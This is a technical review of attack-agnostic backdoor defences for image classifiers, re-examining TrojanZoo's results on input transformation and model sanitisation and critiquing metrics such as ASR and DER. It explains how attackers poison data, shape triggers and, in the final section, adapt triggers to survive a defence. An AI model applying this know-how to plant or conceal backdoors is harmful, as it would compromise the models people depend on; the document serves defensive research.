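# Attack-Agnostic Backdoor Defences: How Much Attack Success Input Transformation and Model Sanitisation Leave

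## Backdoors, the two kinds of defence, and the measures of success

A backdoor, or trojan, in a machine-learning model is behaviour that stays hidden until an input contains a particular signal, the trigger. For example, an image classifier with a backdoor, called a trojan model, classifies ordinary photographs correctly. When the same photographs have a small white square in the corner, it assigns nearly all of them to the target class, which an attacker chose beforehand. The model passes its owner's usual tests because they contain no trigger.

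Training a large network can take weeks on many graphics processors, so people often hand the job to a cloud provider or start from a model that somebody else has trained. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) pointed out that a dishonest provider can then return a network that matches the state of the art on the customer's own training and validation images but fails only on inputs the provider has chosen. Their first such network read handwritten digits.

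The first defences appeared a year later. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how researchers test such defences in 183 papers from 2018 to 2025, and found that nearly 60% of the methods are applied after training, when the model may already contain a backdoor. Many of these methods try to find the backdoor first. Attack-agnostic defences skip that step and change every input, or every model, as if it were suspect. Input transformation changes each input before it reaches the model, and model sanitisation changes the model's weights or structure. Neither shows whether there was a backdoor, so the case for using one rests on measurements of how much attack success it leaves and how much it lowers ordinary accuracy.

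### How an attacker plants a backdoor

Abad and colleagues divide backdoor attacks by whether the attacker tampers with a model's training data, its code or its weights. Tampering with data takes the least access. For example, an attacker can, without touching the model, put stickers on stop signs and hope that others photograph them for a training set.

An attacker who poisons data adds the trigger to M of the N training examples, and the poisoning rate is ε = M/N. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker takes these examples from other classes and relabels them as the target class. *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan et al., 2022) explains that this works well because nothing else in these pictures points to the target class, so the trigger is easy to learn. However, anyone who looks through the data may notice the wrong labels, such as "aeroplane" on a picture of a dog.

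A clean-label attack avoids that risk because the attacker alters only images that truly belong to the target class and leaves their labels alone. But the model can then learn the class from the images' natural content, so it relies little on the trigger. When Zeng and colleagues tried the simplest version on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, they had to poison about 70% of the target class.

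A malicious trainer has more freedom, since whoever runs the training can shape the trigger and the weights together. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *TrojanZoo*, an open platform for comparing attacks and defences, write the trigger as an operation on the image:

$$x \oplus r = (1-m)\odot\big[(1-\alpha)\,x+\alpha\,p(x)\big] + m\odot x$$

Here $x$ is the clean image as a list of $n$ numbers, $r$ is the trigger, and $x \oplus r$ is the triggered image. The mask $m$ is 1 where the image is unchanged and 0 where the trigger goes. The pattern $p(x)$ supplies the trigger's colours, which may be constant, random or dependent on the image. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the pattern is mixed in, and $\odot$ is element-by-element multiplication.

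For a white patch, $m$ is 0 on a few pixels, $\alpha$ is 1 and $p$ is white, so those pixels turn white. For a faint overlay, $m$ is 0 everywhere and $\alpha$ is, say, 0.2. A pixel of brightness 100 under a pattern of brightness 250 then becomes 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 250 = 130.

TrojanZoo calls $\alpha$ transparency, and in its experiments a higher $\alpha$ makes the trigger fainter, the opposite of its effect in the formula. The success rates of most attacks there drop sharply once $\alpha$ passes 0.6, so the frequent setting of 0.8 is a hard test for the attacker.

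The attacker wants triggered images in the target class and clean images in their own classes, and the training objective has one term for each:

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal R,\ \theta}\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)\in\mathcal T}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x\oplus r),\,t)+\lambda\,\ell(f_\theta(x),\,y)\big]$$

The model $f_\theta$ has weights $\theta$ and returns a probability for every class. $\mathcal T$ is the training set of images $x$ with true labels $y$, and $\mathbb E$ is the average over it. The loss $\ell$ grows as the model's output moves away from the label it is compared with, $t$ is the target class, and $\lambda$ sets the weight the attacker gives to clean accuracy relative to attack success. $\mathcal R$ is the set of triggers the attacker will accept, for instance only small or faint ones. Some attacks fix the trigger $r$ in advance and search over $\theta$ alone.

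An attacker who only poisons data never runs this minimisation, but the victim's ordinary training approximates it. With dirty labels, the training loss averages over M triggered examples and N − M clean ones, which sets $\lambda$ to roughly $(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the clean examples weigh nine times as much as the triggered ones, yet the model still learns the backdoor. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, poisoned CIFAR-10 at that rate with a faint overlay. The trojan model classified 93.44% of clean test images correctly and 97.71% of triggered ones as the target class.

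### The attacks that recur

Nine attacks come up repeatedly in the comparisons of defences. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is the largest of the benchmarks, with 20 attacks and 32 defences. It sorts attacks by whether a person can see the trigger, whether the trigger is the same on every image, and whether the poisoned images keep their true labels. It covers eight of the nine attacks, and Zeng and colleagues describe the ninth, Narcissus.

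| Attack | What serves as the trigger | Visible | Same on every image | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | a small patch that replaces the pixels under it | yes | yes | dirty |
| Blended | a second picture, faintly mixed into the whole image | no | yes | dirty |
| LF (low frequency) | a smooth pattern without sharp detail | no | yes | dirty |
| SSBA (sample-specific) | a short string that a network hides in the image | no | no | dirty |
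| WaNet | a slight warp of the whole image | no | no | dirty |
| Input-aware | a pattern that a generator makes for each image | yes | no | dirty |
| SIG | a sine wave across the image | no | yes | clean |
| Label-consistent (LC) | a patch, on images that the attacker has made harder to recognise | yes | yes | clean |
| Narcissus | faint noise that points a model towards the target class | no | yes | clean |

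"Invisible" is used loosely here. The Blended trigger in Wu, Chen and colleagues' *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"* is a Hello Kitty picture at a weight of 0.2, which an attentive person might well notice. Their BadNets trigger is a white square of 3 × 3 pixels in the lower right corner.

WaNet counts as an input-specific attack because its one fixed warp changes different pixels in every picture. Both WaNet and Input-aware need a malicious trainer, because the attacker has to teach the model to react to the right distortion and ignore similar ones. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020) measured how well the model ignores the wrong triggers by adding one image's trigger to another, clean image. The model still classified these images correctly 88.16% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 96.80% on GTSRB, a set of traffic signs.

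According to Zeng and colleagues, the label-consistent attack gets round the clean-label difficulty by making the images' natural content harder to learn. The attacker adds adversarial noise to target-class images, or uses a generative network to blend in features of other classes, and then adds an arbitrary patch, which is now easier to learn than that content. In the BackdoorBench supplement's account, the attacker instead pushes a target-class image close to a triggered image from another class in a model's internal features, a technique Zeng and colleagues attribute to another attack.

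Narcissus uses optimised noise as its trigger instead of an arbitrary pattern. The attacker needs only examples of the target class and some loosely related public images, and optimises the noise to increase a stand-in model's confidence in the target class. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, poisoning 0.05% of the training data caused 85.81% of triggered test images to be classified as the target class. Earlier clean-label attacks achieved 1.72% at the same poisoning rate.

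### Changing everything, or detecting first

Input transformation, which Pang and colleagues call input reformation, assumes that a triggered image usually has to look much like its clean original to avoid notice. A change that keeps the picture recognisable may therefore disable the trigger while the model still classifies the image correctly. The defender might shrink each image and enlarge it again, average the model's predictions over several noisy copies, or rebuild the image with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and then reconstructs images.

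Model sanitisation happens once, before the model goes into use. The simplest method is fine-tuning, which continues the model's training for a while on clean images. Fine-pruning first removes the neurons that clean images seldom activate, on the theory that the backdoor uses this spare capacity, and then fine-tunes the model. Adversarial retraining trains the model to resist small disturbances in general, treating a trigger as one of them.

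Filtering and inspection methods look for signs of a backdoor before they act. STRIP, a filter, mixes an incoming image with clean ones. If the model's prediction hardly varies across the mixtures, a trigger is probably dominating it. Neural Cleanse, an inspection method, searches for the smallest change that would make the model assign images of other classes to a given class. It repeats this for every class, and an abnormally small change suggests a backdoor.

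If a defence relies on detection, any backdoor it misses stays in the model. Neural Cleanse repairs a model only after flagging it, and in Zhu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 the attack success of LF, SSBA and WaNet was 99.06%, 97.07% and 98.90% both before and after the method ran. Clean accuracy did not change either, so the search for a backdoor had presumably found nothing. Wu and colleagues reran the method with five random seeds and likewise found that attack success fell considerably when the search found the backdoor and stayed high when it did not. An attack-agnostic defence does not depend on detection, but it has the drawback of treating clean inputs and clean models too.

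Some methods are borderline cases of input transformation. The January 2024 edition of *BackdoorBench*, by Wu, Chen and colleagues, mentions Februus in its survey of earlier work. Februus uses a heat map of the model's attention to locate a trigger, then paints over that region. It alters the input, but its success depends on locating the trigger correctly. ConFoc fits the definition better because it changes the image's style to break the trigger, without having to locate it.

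Input transformation needs no access to the model's weights, so a customer who can only send images to a remote service can still shrink them first. But it adds computation to every input while a user waits, sometimes a lot. Averaging over noisy copies, for example, requires running the model many times for a single answer. Methods that rebuild the image also need a trained network and the data to train it.

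Sanitisation needs the model's weights and usually clean reserve data, a small set of examples that the defender trusts. BackdoorBench gives most such methods 5% of the training set, which is 2,500 images on CIFAR-10. A few methods need no clean data, such as CLP, which uses only the weights to choose which neurons to prune. Abad and colleagues call a clean set a standard assumption in the literature, where researchers also use it to measure accuracy. Sanitisation takes place before deployment and leaves the model about as fast as before, so Pang and colleagues time it per model, but time input transformation per input.

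### The measures

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the target class. Residual ASR is the ASR after a defence. TrojanZoo's attack rate deduction (ARD) is the ASR before the defence minus the ASR after it. ARD means little without the ASR before the defence, because a deduction of 60 points leaves a residual ASR of 2% if the attack began at 62%, but 40% if it began at 100%.

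Trojan misclassification confidence (TMC) is the model's average confidence in the target class over the triggered images for which the attack succeeds. Pang and colleagues use it to distinguish attacks with equal ASR. After a defence, TMC covers only the triggered images that the model still classifies as the target class, so it can be high even when the residual ASR is low.

Clean accuracy drop is the accuracy on clean images before the defence minus the accuracy after it. TrojanZoo instead uses this name for the accuracy a model loses when the attacker plants the backdoor.

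Recovery accuracy is the share of triggered images that the defended model assigns to their true class. For example, a trigger might make a car read a stop sign as a speed limit, and after the defence the car might read it as a yield sign. The attack has then failed, but the car still misreads the sign. *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection* (2023) reports this measure as PACC and sets the defender two goals, a low ASR and a high PACC. Wu and colleagues call it robust accuracy and note that the sum of it and the ASR cannot exceed 1. The remainder is the share of triggered images assigned to neither the true class nor the attacker's target.

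A single number that covers both attack success and clean accuracy is the defence effectiveness rating, or DER:

$$\text{DER}=\frac{\max(0,\ \text{fall in ASR})-\max(0,\ \text{fall in clean accuracy})+1}{2}$$

Wu and colleagues credit it to Zhu and colleagues, whose published results fit this formula. In the first row of their table, fine-tuning reduces the ASR of BadNets from 93.79% to 1.70% and clean accuracy from 91.82% to 90.29%. The formula gives (0.9209 − 0.0153 + 1) / 2 = 0.9528, which matches the 95.28% in the table. The check matters because *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) prints the formula with the two terms swapped and the 1 inside a bracket. Read literally, with both terms measured as falls, that version would give a perfect defence a score of −1.

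A rating of 1 means that the ASR fell from 100% to zero with no loss of accuracy, and 0 means that the ASR did not fall while accuracy dropped to zero. A defence that changes nothing therefore scores 0.5, which makes middling scores look better than they are. Neural Cleanse gets 0.5 for the three attacks that it missed. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) still uses the rating to compare its detector with BackdoorBench's defences. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, it reports an average of 0.63 for its best online method and 0.59 for the strongest rival, both closer to 0.5 than to 1. Such scores are also taken at the operating point that gives the highest rating, which makes them more favourable.

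The highest possible rating also depends on the attack's initial ASR, which is hidden when ratings are averaged over strong and weak attacks. Since the ASR cannot fall by more than its initial value, the maximum rating is (1 + initial ASR) / 2. Zhu and colleagues include a version of BadNets that maps every class to a different one, with an initial ASR of 74.42%. No defence could score above 0.872 on it, so their own method's 0.867 is close to the maximum.

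The rating gives a point of clean accuracy the same weight as a point of attack success, which few people who run a classifier would accept. In the same experiments, ABL, a defence that acts during training, reduced the ASR of SIG to zero but also cut clean accuracy from 84.49% to 48.06%, and it still received a rating of 0.807. The max(0, ...) terms also treat any gain in accuracy as no change, which affects the accuracy losses that benchmarks report.

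Wu and colleagues added a companion measure, the robust improvement rate, which uses the same formula but replaces the fall in ASR with the rise in recovery accuracy. Two further measures assess the model as a whole rather than its individual predictions. The anomaly index is an outlier score used to classify a model as trojaned or clean, and the backdoor existence coefficient estimates how much of a backdoor remains in a defended model.

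### An invented example

For example, a test set might contain 10,000 images in ten equal classes. To measure attack success, an evaluator excludes the 1,000 images of the target class and adds the trigger to the other 9,000. The trojan model assigns 8,700 of these to the target class before the defence and 450 afterwards. Clean accuracy falls from 93.0% to 91.5%.

The ASR was 8,700 / 9,000 = 96.7%, and the residual ASR is 450 / 9,000 = 5.0%. The ARD is 91.7 points, and the clean accuracy drop is 1.5 points. The rating is (0.917 − 0.015 + 1) / 2, or about 0.95. These figures don't show how the model now classifies the 8,550 triggered images outside the target class. If it classifies 7,650 of them correctly, recovery accuracy is 7,650 / 9,000 = 85%, and the other 900, a tenth of all triggered images, are assigned to wrong classes other than the target.

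Now suppose that a defence damages the model so badly that it labels every image "frog", and that the target class was "aeroplane". No triggered image is classified as the target class, so residual ASR is zero, better than the working defence's 5.0%. Clean accuracy is 10%, because one image in ten is a frog. The rating is (0.967 − 0.830 + 1) / 2 = 0.57, higher than the 0.50 for leaving the trojan model alone.

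Recovery accuracy shows the damage. It is 11%, because the model labels all 9,000 triggered images as frogs and only 1,000 of them are. Before the defence, 300 images resisted the trigger, and the robust improvement rate is between 0.12 and 0.14, depending on how many of those the trojan model classified correctly. A low residual ASR is evidence of a good defence only when read alongside clean accuracy, and preferably recovery accuracy too.

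### Why a clean model's ASR is not zero

A model that never had a backdoor still misclassifies some images as the target class. At 93% accuracy, with errors spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, this would happen to about 0.8% of the images from other classes. The trigger can raise this rate by covering or distorting part of the image.

Some triggers produce a high ASR even on a clean model, because they already resemble the target class. *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers* (2022) measured an ASR of up to 45.65% for optimised triggers on a clean model, and 98.98% with the backdoor in place. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) found the same effect in text, where language classifiers trained only on clean data gave a high ASR when the trigger was a writing style. The sensible baseline for such attacks is a clean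 model's ASR under the same trigger. If a defended model still gives 40%, the backdoor may be gone and the trigger may be working as an ordinary adversarial perturbation. Narcissus is probably another such attack. Zeng and colleagues found that its trigger contains features as persistent as those of the target class, so attempts to remove it hurt the model's accuracy first.

Mistakenly including target-class images when measuring ASR can raise the floor much further. If the trigger is added to all 10,000 images in the invented test set, a clean model with 93% accuracy gets 930 of the 1,000 target-class images right, and each of these counts as a successful attack. Another 70 or so images from other classes, misclassified as the target, bring the ASR to 10%, even though the model has no backdoor. With 100 balanced classes, the same mistake adds only about one percentage point.

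*BITE* (2022), on attacks against text classifiers, measures ASR only on test items from outside the target class, so correct answers on target-class items do not raise it. BackdoorBench must do the same if the sum of its ASR and recovery accuracy is never to exceed 1, since a correct answer on a target-class image would count towards both. TrojanZoo's results suggest that Pang and colleagues include the target class. Two attacks that failed with a faint trigger score 11.5% and 10.3% on CIFAR-10, and one of them scores 1.0% on CIFAR-100, which is close to the share of images in a single class of each dataset. Adversarial retraining leaves an ASR of about 10% for most attacks on CIFAR-10. This looks like the minimum that results from including the target class, though a model that guessed at random would produce the same figure.

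Researchers also disagree about how low the ASR must be for a defence to count as successful. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) sets the threshold at 20%, while *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (2021) requires targeted misclassification below 1%. The 5.0% in the invented example meets only the first standard. If a test on ten balanced classes includes images from the target class, even a clean model would fail the 1% standard, because a tenth of the images belong to that class and the model would classify most of them correctly.

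## TrojanZoo: eight attacks against five defences

Pang and colleagues made the first broad comparison of input transformation and model sanitisation under the same attacks. Until then, researchers usually tested a new defence against only a few attacks, each with its own triggers, datasets and networks, so their figures were hard to compare. In an early version of the paper, from December 2020, Pang and colleagues named only two other platforms for backdoor experiments, one with three attacks and three defences and the other with a single attack.

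Pang and colleagues presented a revised version at the IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy in June 2022. It adds standard deviations, but its results for attack-agnostic defences are identical to those from 2020, so they cover no later attacks or defences.

The defence tests use CIFAR-10 and ResNet18, a common image-recognition network. Without a backdoor, it classifies 95.4% of clean test images correctly. For each attack, Pang and colleagues built ten trojan models and tested each on 100 images, with and without the trigger, so each result is an average over 1,000 triggered images. When the ASR is near 10%, chance shifts the average by about one point, so a difference between 10.1% and 10.8% means little.

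### The eight attacks

In all eight attacks, the attacker builds the trojan model and the victim downloads it.

| Attack | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| BadNets | retrains a clean model with a fixed patch as the trigger |
| TrojanNN | first tunes the patch's colours to excite a few neurons that clean images seldom activate, then retrains the model |
| Reflection | uses another picture as the trigger, blended in like a reflection in glass |
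| Targeted | puts the trigger in a random place on each training image, so that it works anywhere |
| Latent Backdoor | pushes the internal features of triggered images towards those of the target class, so that the backdoor survives later fine-tuning |
| ESB (Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor) | adds a small extra network that recognises the trigger and overwrites the model's answer |
| ABE (Adversarial Backdoor Embedding) | trains the model until a second network can't tell triggered images from clean ones by their internal features |
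| IMC (Input-Model Co-optimisation) | optimises the trigger and the model together |

According to TrojanZoo's documentation, IMC is the lead author's own attack, an extension of TrojanNN that keeps adjusting the trigger while the model retrains.

The defence tests apparently used opaque triggers of 3 × 3 pixels, the setting Pang and colleagues give for their tests of other defences. ESB's starting ASR of 100% supports this, because ESB fails when the trigger is faint.

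### Three input transformations

Randomised smoothing adds a little random noise to many copies of the incoming image, runs the model on each copy and averages the answers:

$$\bar f(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_\theta(x+\eta_i),\qquad \eta_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Here $N$ is the number of copies, and $\eta_i$ is the noise for copy $i$, with standard deviation $\sigma$. The method comes from research on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a clean model. Such an image often lies just across a class boundary from its original, so many of its noisy neighbours fall on the correct side. The defender assumes that the model also classifies most of a triggered image's noisy neighbours correctly.

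This is doubtful for a trojan model, because the attacker has trained it to confidently predict the target class whenever the trigger is present, and every noisy copy still contains the trigger. The noise in these tests was also very weak. Pang and colleagues used 100 copies with $\sigma = 0.01$, about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

A rough calculation shows that the noise has little effect on an opaque patch. On a mid-grey area, a white patch of 3 × 3 pixels changes 27 numbers (nine pixels in three colours) by 0.5 each, so the triggered image is at a distance of √(27 × 0.5²) = 2.6 from the clean one. The noise moves the image by only about 0.01 × √3,072 = 0.55, and in a random direction, so practically no noisy copy gets close to the clean image.

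Down-upsampling shrinks the image and enlarges it again. Shrinking blends neighbouring pixels, and enlarging can't restore the lost detail. The defender assumes that the model recognises objects by large features, such as an outline, which survive this treatment, and that the trigger works only if its exact pixels are preserved. Pang and colleagues used a mild setting here too, shrinking each side to 95% of its length, which turns a 32 × 32 image into one of about 30 × 30.

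Manifold projection rebuilds every incoming image with an autoencoder before classification. The "manifold" is the set of natural-looking images. The defender trains the autoencoder to compress and reconstruct ordinary images, and assumes that a triggered image and its clean original will have nearly the same reconstruction because the autoencoder hasn't learned to reproduce triggers. However, the reconstruction also blurs real details that the classifier needs.

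### Two ways to sanitise the model

In fine-pruning, the defender runs clean images through the model, removes the neurons that respond least, on the assumption that they hold the backdoor, and then fine-tunes the rest. The fine-tuning is meant to counter an attacker who expects pruning and moves the backdoor into neurons that respond more to clean images.

It isn't clear how much of the network Pang and colleagues pruned. They list a pruning ratio of 0.95, but TrojanZoo's documentation gives a default of 0.02, with 50 clean images and ten epochs (passes through the data). The documentation defines the ratio as the share of neurons to remove, which would mean 95% in the paper and 2% in the software. Perhaps 0.95 was instead the share they kept. TrojanZoo's code repository has example scripts for reproducing the paper's results, but anyone who uses the documented fine-pruning defaults may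 be testing a different defence.

Adversarial retraining continues the model's training on images altered to be as confusing as possible:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner step searches for a disturbance $\delta$ that raises the loss as much as possible without changing any pixel value by more than $\epsilon$. The outer step adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the model still gives the true label $y$. Pang and colleagues let each pixel value change by up to 8 levels out of 255, search for $\delta$ in seven steps, and retrain for 50 epochs.

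An opaque white patch can change a pixel by 100 levels or more, so it isn't the small disturbance that the defender assumes a trigger to be. If the method works on such patches, it must be for a broader reason. The model may become less sensitive to small patterns in general, or 50 epochs of training with correct labels may overwrite the backdoor.

Pang and colleagues may have given both sanitisation methods a lot of clean data. In the 2020 version, they reserve 40% of each dataset for fine-tuning. If each method could use all of it, it had 24,000 CIFAR-10 images, almost ten times the 2,500 that BackdoorBench gives most sanitisation methods.

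### How much attack success remains

Pang and colleagues report attack rate deductions. The table below shows the residual ASR in per cent, which is the starting ASR minus the deduction. The figures in brackets are the TMC, the model's confidence in the target class.

| Attack | No defence | Randomised smoothing | Down-upsampling | Manifold projection | Fine-pruning | Adversarial retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
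| BadNets | 93.3 (0.99) | 92.8 (0.99) | 91.1 (0.99) | 87.3 (0.99) | 10.4 (0.60) | 10.1 (0.84) |
| TrojanNN | 99.9 (1.00) | 99.9 (1.00) | 99.5 (1.00) | 62.5 (1.00) | 13.4 (0.64) | 10.3 (0.85) |
| Reflection | 99.8 (1.00) | 99.8 (1.00) | 94.4 (1.00) | 21.2 (1.00) | 10.7 (0.73) | 10.0 (0.62) |
| Targeted | 96.7 (0.99) | 96.4 (0.99) | 28.9 (1.00) | 85.7 (0.99) | 58.7 (0.89) | 10.5 (0.63) |
| Latent Backdoor | 100.0 (1.00) | 100.0 (1.00) | 95.9 (1.00) | 57.4 (1.00) | 72.4 (0.82) | 9.9 (0.83) |
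| ESB | 100.0 (0.86) | 10.9 (0.86) | 10.1 (0.86) | 12.2 (0.86) | 0.0 (0.81) | 0.0 (0.86) |
| ABE | 95.3 (0.99) | 94.8 (0.99) | 94.8 (0.99) | 90.7 (0.99) | 10.8 (0.64) | 10.0 (0.81) |
| IMC | 100.0 (1.00) | 100.0 (1.00) | 99.8 (1.00) | 84.0 (1.00) | 73.1 (0.83) | 10.3 (0.83) |
| Average ASR | 98.1 | 86.8 | 76.8 | 62.6 | 31.2 | 8.9 |
| Clean accuracy drop (points) | – | 0.3 to 0.6 | 4.0 to 4.9 | 10.8 to 11.9 | −0.3 to 0.4 | 10.4 to 11.4 |

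Pang and colleagues conclude that manifold projection is the most robust input transformation and adversarial retraining the most robust form of sanitisation. On average this is correct, but manifold projection is the best of a weak group. Under six of the eight attacks, it leaves more than half of the triggered images classified as the target class, and ABE keeps an ASR of 90.7%. It is hard to see why they describe the method as seemingly effective against all the attacks.

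Down-upsampling works better than manifold projection against the Targeted attack, reducing the ASR to 28.9%, while manifold projection leaves 85.7%. Pang and colleagues don't explain this difference. It is unlikely to be noise, because the standard deviations of the two reductions are 12.8 and 4.1 points.

Randomised smoothing and down-upsampling perform poorly as much because of their mild settings as because of the methods themselves. Smoothing barely reduces attack success, except against ESB, and it lowers clean accuracy just as little. Stronger noise or more shrinking might disable more triggers while lowering clean accuracy further, but these results can't show which settings would balance the two better.

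Whenever an attack still succeeds against an input transformation, the model's confidence in the target class is as high as it was without a defence. Under fine-pruning, TMC falls to between 0.60 and 0.73 for the four attacks whose ASR drops to about 10–13%, but stays between 0.82 and 0.89 for Targeted, Latent Backdoor and IMC, which keep most of their success.

### What the defences cost in clean accuracy

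A clean model loses about as much accuracy as a trojan one. On a model with no backdoor, manifold projection lowers clean accuracy from 95.4% to 84.2%, and adversarial retraining lowers it to 84.3%. Either defence would more than triple the error rate, from 4.6% to almost 16%, with no benefit to the model's owner.

Fine-pruning lowers clean accuracy by at most 0.4 points, and raises it by 0.3 on ABE. It leaves less attack success than manifold projection does on all eight attacks except Latent Backdoor. On this evidence, a defender who can change the model's weights has little reason to choose manifold projection.

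Pang and colleagues conclude more generally that attack-agnostic defences trade robustness against accuracy. They say input transformation keeps accuracy high but fails against most attacks, while sanitisation works but lowers accuracy a lot. This describes randomised smoothing and adversarial retraining well. But manifold projection, an input transformation, lowers accuracy by 11 points, and fine-pruning, a sanitisation method, barely lowers it. With only five defences, each at a single setting, the differences probably reflect the particular methods more than the two families.

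Pang and colleagues don't report recovery accuracy, so it is unknown how many triggered images return to their true class after adversarial retraining.

### Is 10% the lowest possible score?

Adversarial retraining leaves an ASR between 9.9% and 10.5% on seven quite different attacks. Partly removed backdoors would probably vary more than that. A likelier explanation is that the test includes target-class images, which set a floor on the ASR.

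If the retrained model no longer reacts to the trigger, then at 84% clean accuracy, correctly classified target-class images add 8.4 points to the ASR and ordinary errors on the other classes add about 1.6. The total, 10.0%, is almost exactly what Pang and colleagues measured.

Their results on ten classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, fit this explanation. The six attacks that fail there when the trigger is faint all have an ASR between 11.2% and 12.0%. TrojanZoo's documentation also shows that an attack has no particular source class by default. This is compatible with testing on every class, though the setting may concern only the choice of training images to poison.

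Two results fit less well with the explanation that the remaining "successes" on BadNets are mostly target-class images. Models have a clean accuracy of about 95% after fine-pruning, and such models are usually very confident about images they classify correctly. An average confidence of 0.60 would therefore be surprisingly low for target-class images.

The other anomaly is ESB, whose ASR falls to 0.0% under both sanitisation methods. If the test included target-class images, the model must have misclassified every one of them. Pang and colleagues also report TMCs of 0.81 and 0.86, although TMC should be an average over successful attacks and there were none. Perhaps they measured ESB differently, for instance by looking only at the output of the extra network.

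The 10% floor is an inference. If it is right, adversarial retraining completely disabled all eight backdoors, as measured by ASR, and fine-pruning completely disabled BadNets, Reflection, ABE and ESB and almost completely disabled TrojanNN. If the test left out target-class images, ordinary errors would explain only about 1.8 points of the ASR after adversarial retraining, leaving about 8 points of attack success. In either case, adversarial retraining has the best record of the five defences.

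### Why fine-pruning fails on some attacks

Pang and colleagues say that fine-pruning works against most attacks except Latent Backdoor and IMC. The Targeted attack is also an exception, with a residual ASR of 58.7%, but they don't discuss it.

To explain the results for Latent Backdoor and IMC, TrojanZoo points to how the attacker optimises the backdoor. TrojanNN builds its trigger around a few selected neurons. If clean images seldom activate those neurons, pruning removes them and the backdoor with them. Latent Backdoor and IMC optimise over all the neurons, so removing a small group of unused ones would not disable the trigger.

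They also measured how far the trigger and clean images use different neurons. For each kind of image, they took the most active neurons in the layer just before the output and computed the neuron-separation ratio:

$$\text{NSR}=1-\frac{|N_t\cap N_c|}{|N_t\cup N_c|}$$

$N_t$ is the set of most active neurons for triggered images and $N_c$ the set for clean ones. The ratio is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if they share no neurons. For a clean model it is 0.03.

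| Attack | NSR before fine-pruning | NSR after fine-pruning | Residual ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.59 | 0.20 | 10.4 |
| TrojanNN | 0.61 | 0.19 | 13.4 |
| Reflection | 0.65 | 0.27 | 10.7 |
| ABE | 0.54 | 0.18 | 10.8 |
| Latent Backdoor | 0.61 | 0.37 | 72.4 |
| IMC | 0.64 | 0.38 | 73.1 |

After fine-pruning, the two surviving backdoors, Latent Backdoor and IMC, have the highest separation, as one would expect if triggered images still activate the network differently from clean images. The values before fine-pruning give less support to Pang and colleagues' explanation that these backdoors survived because they share neurons with clean images. If so, their separation should have been lower than that of the other attacks from the start, but it was about the same. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe both attacks as embedding their triggers in a few neurons, which is close to the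 opposite of this explanation.

A simpler reason may be that the two backdoors survive fine-tuning. In another experiment, with fainter triggers, Pang and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network without pruning. The ASR of BadNets fell from 72.4% to 30.4%, TrojanNN from 91.5% to 27.1%, and Reflection from 79.2% to 12.4%. Latent Backdoor and IMC both started at 100% and fell only to 95.3% and 88.7%. The attacks divided the same way under fine-pruning, and Latent Backdoor's inventors designed it to resist fine-tuning.

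This experiment is also indirect evidence that adversarial retraining does more than train the model for longer. Ordinary fine-tuning hardly affects Latent Backdoor and IMC, whereas adversarial retraining lowers the attack success of both to about 10%. The study has no direct test, which would compare adversarial retraining with 50 epochs of ordinary training on the same data.

### Why nearly everything defeats ESB

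ESB leaves the original network unchanged and relies on an extra network to recognise one exact pattern. Even weak noise or a slight blur changes the pattern enough to prevent recognition, so the model returns the original network's answer. Sanitisation can break the extra network by changing its weights. Most model-inspection methods miss ESB because they examine the original network, which is intact.

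Including ESB in the average makes the weakest defences look better than they are. Randomised smoothing leaves an average ASR of 86.8% across all eight attacks, but 97.7% across the other seven, which started at an average of 97.9%. A customer who knows which architecture to expect can also easily expose ESB by checking the delivered model for extra parts.

Down-upsampling reduces ESB's ASR by 89.9 points on average, but with a standard deviation of 22.7. If that is the spread across the ten trojan models, nine models could have lost about 97 points each and one only about 22.

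### Running time

On one graphics processor, fine-pruning took 2,100 seconds per model, or 35 minutes, and adversarial retraining 17,000 seconds, or almost five hours.

Manifold projection took 24 seconds. If this is the time per image, as for other input transformations, the method would be too slow for most purposes, even on pictures of 32 × 32 pixels. A small autoencoder normally needs a fraction of a second, so the figure may include its training. Pang and colleagues list no times for down-upsampling or randomised smoothing.

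### Attacks that anticipate the defence

In all the results so far, the attacker didn't prepare for the defence. Pang and colleagues also built adaptive versions of IMC, including one for manifold projection and one for adversarial retraining.

To counter manifold projection, the attacker trains an autoencoder as a stand-in for the defender's. During the attack's optimisation, every image passes through this autoencoder first, so the resulting trigger still works after reconstruction. With a 6 × 6 trigger, this increased the ASR under manifold projection by 80%.

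The reported increase also suggests that manifold projection does better against larger triggers. With a 6 × 6 trigger, the ordinary IMC attack had an ASR of at most 20% if the increase was 80 percentage points, or at most 56% if it was a relative increase of 80%. Both limits are well below the 84.0% in the main comparison, where the trigger was apparently only 3 × 3, so the ranking of the defences may depend on trigger size.

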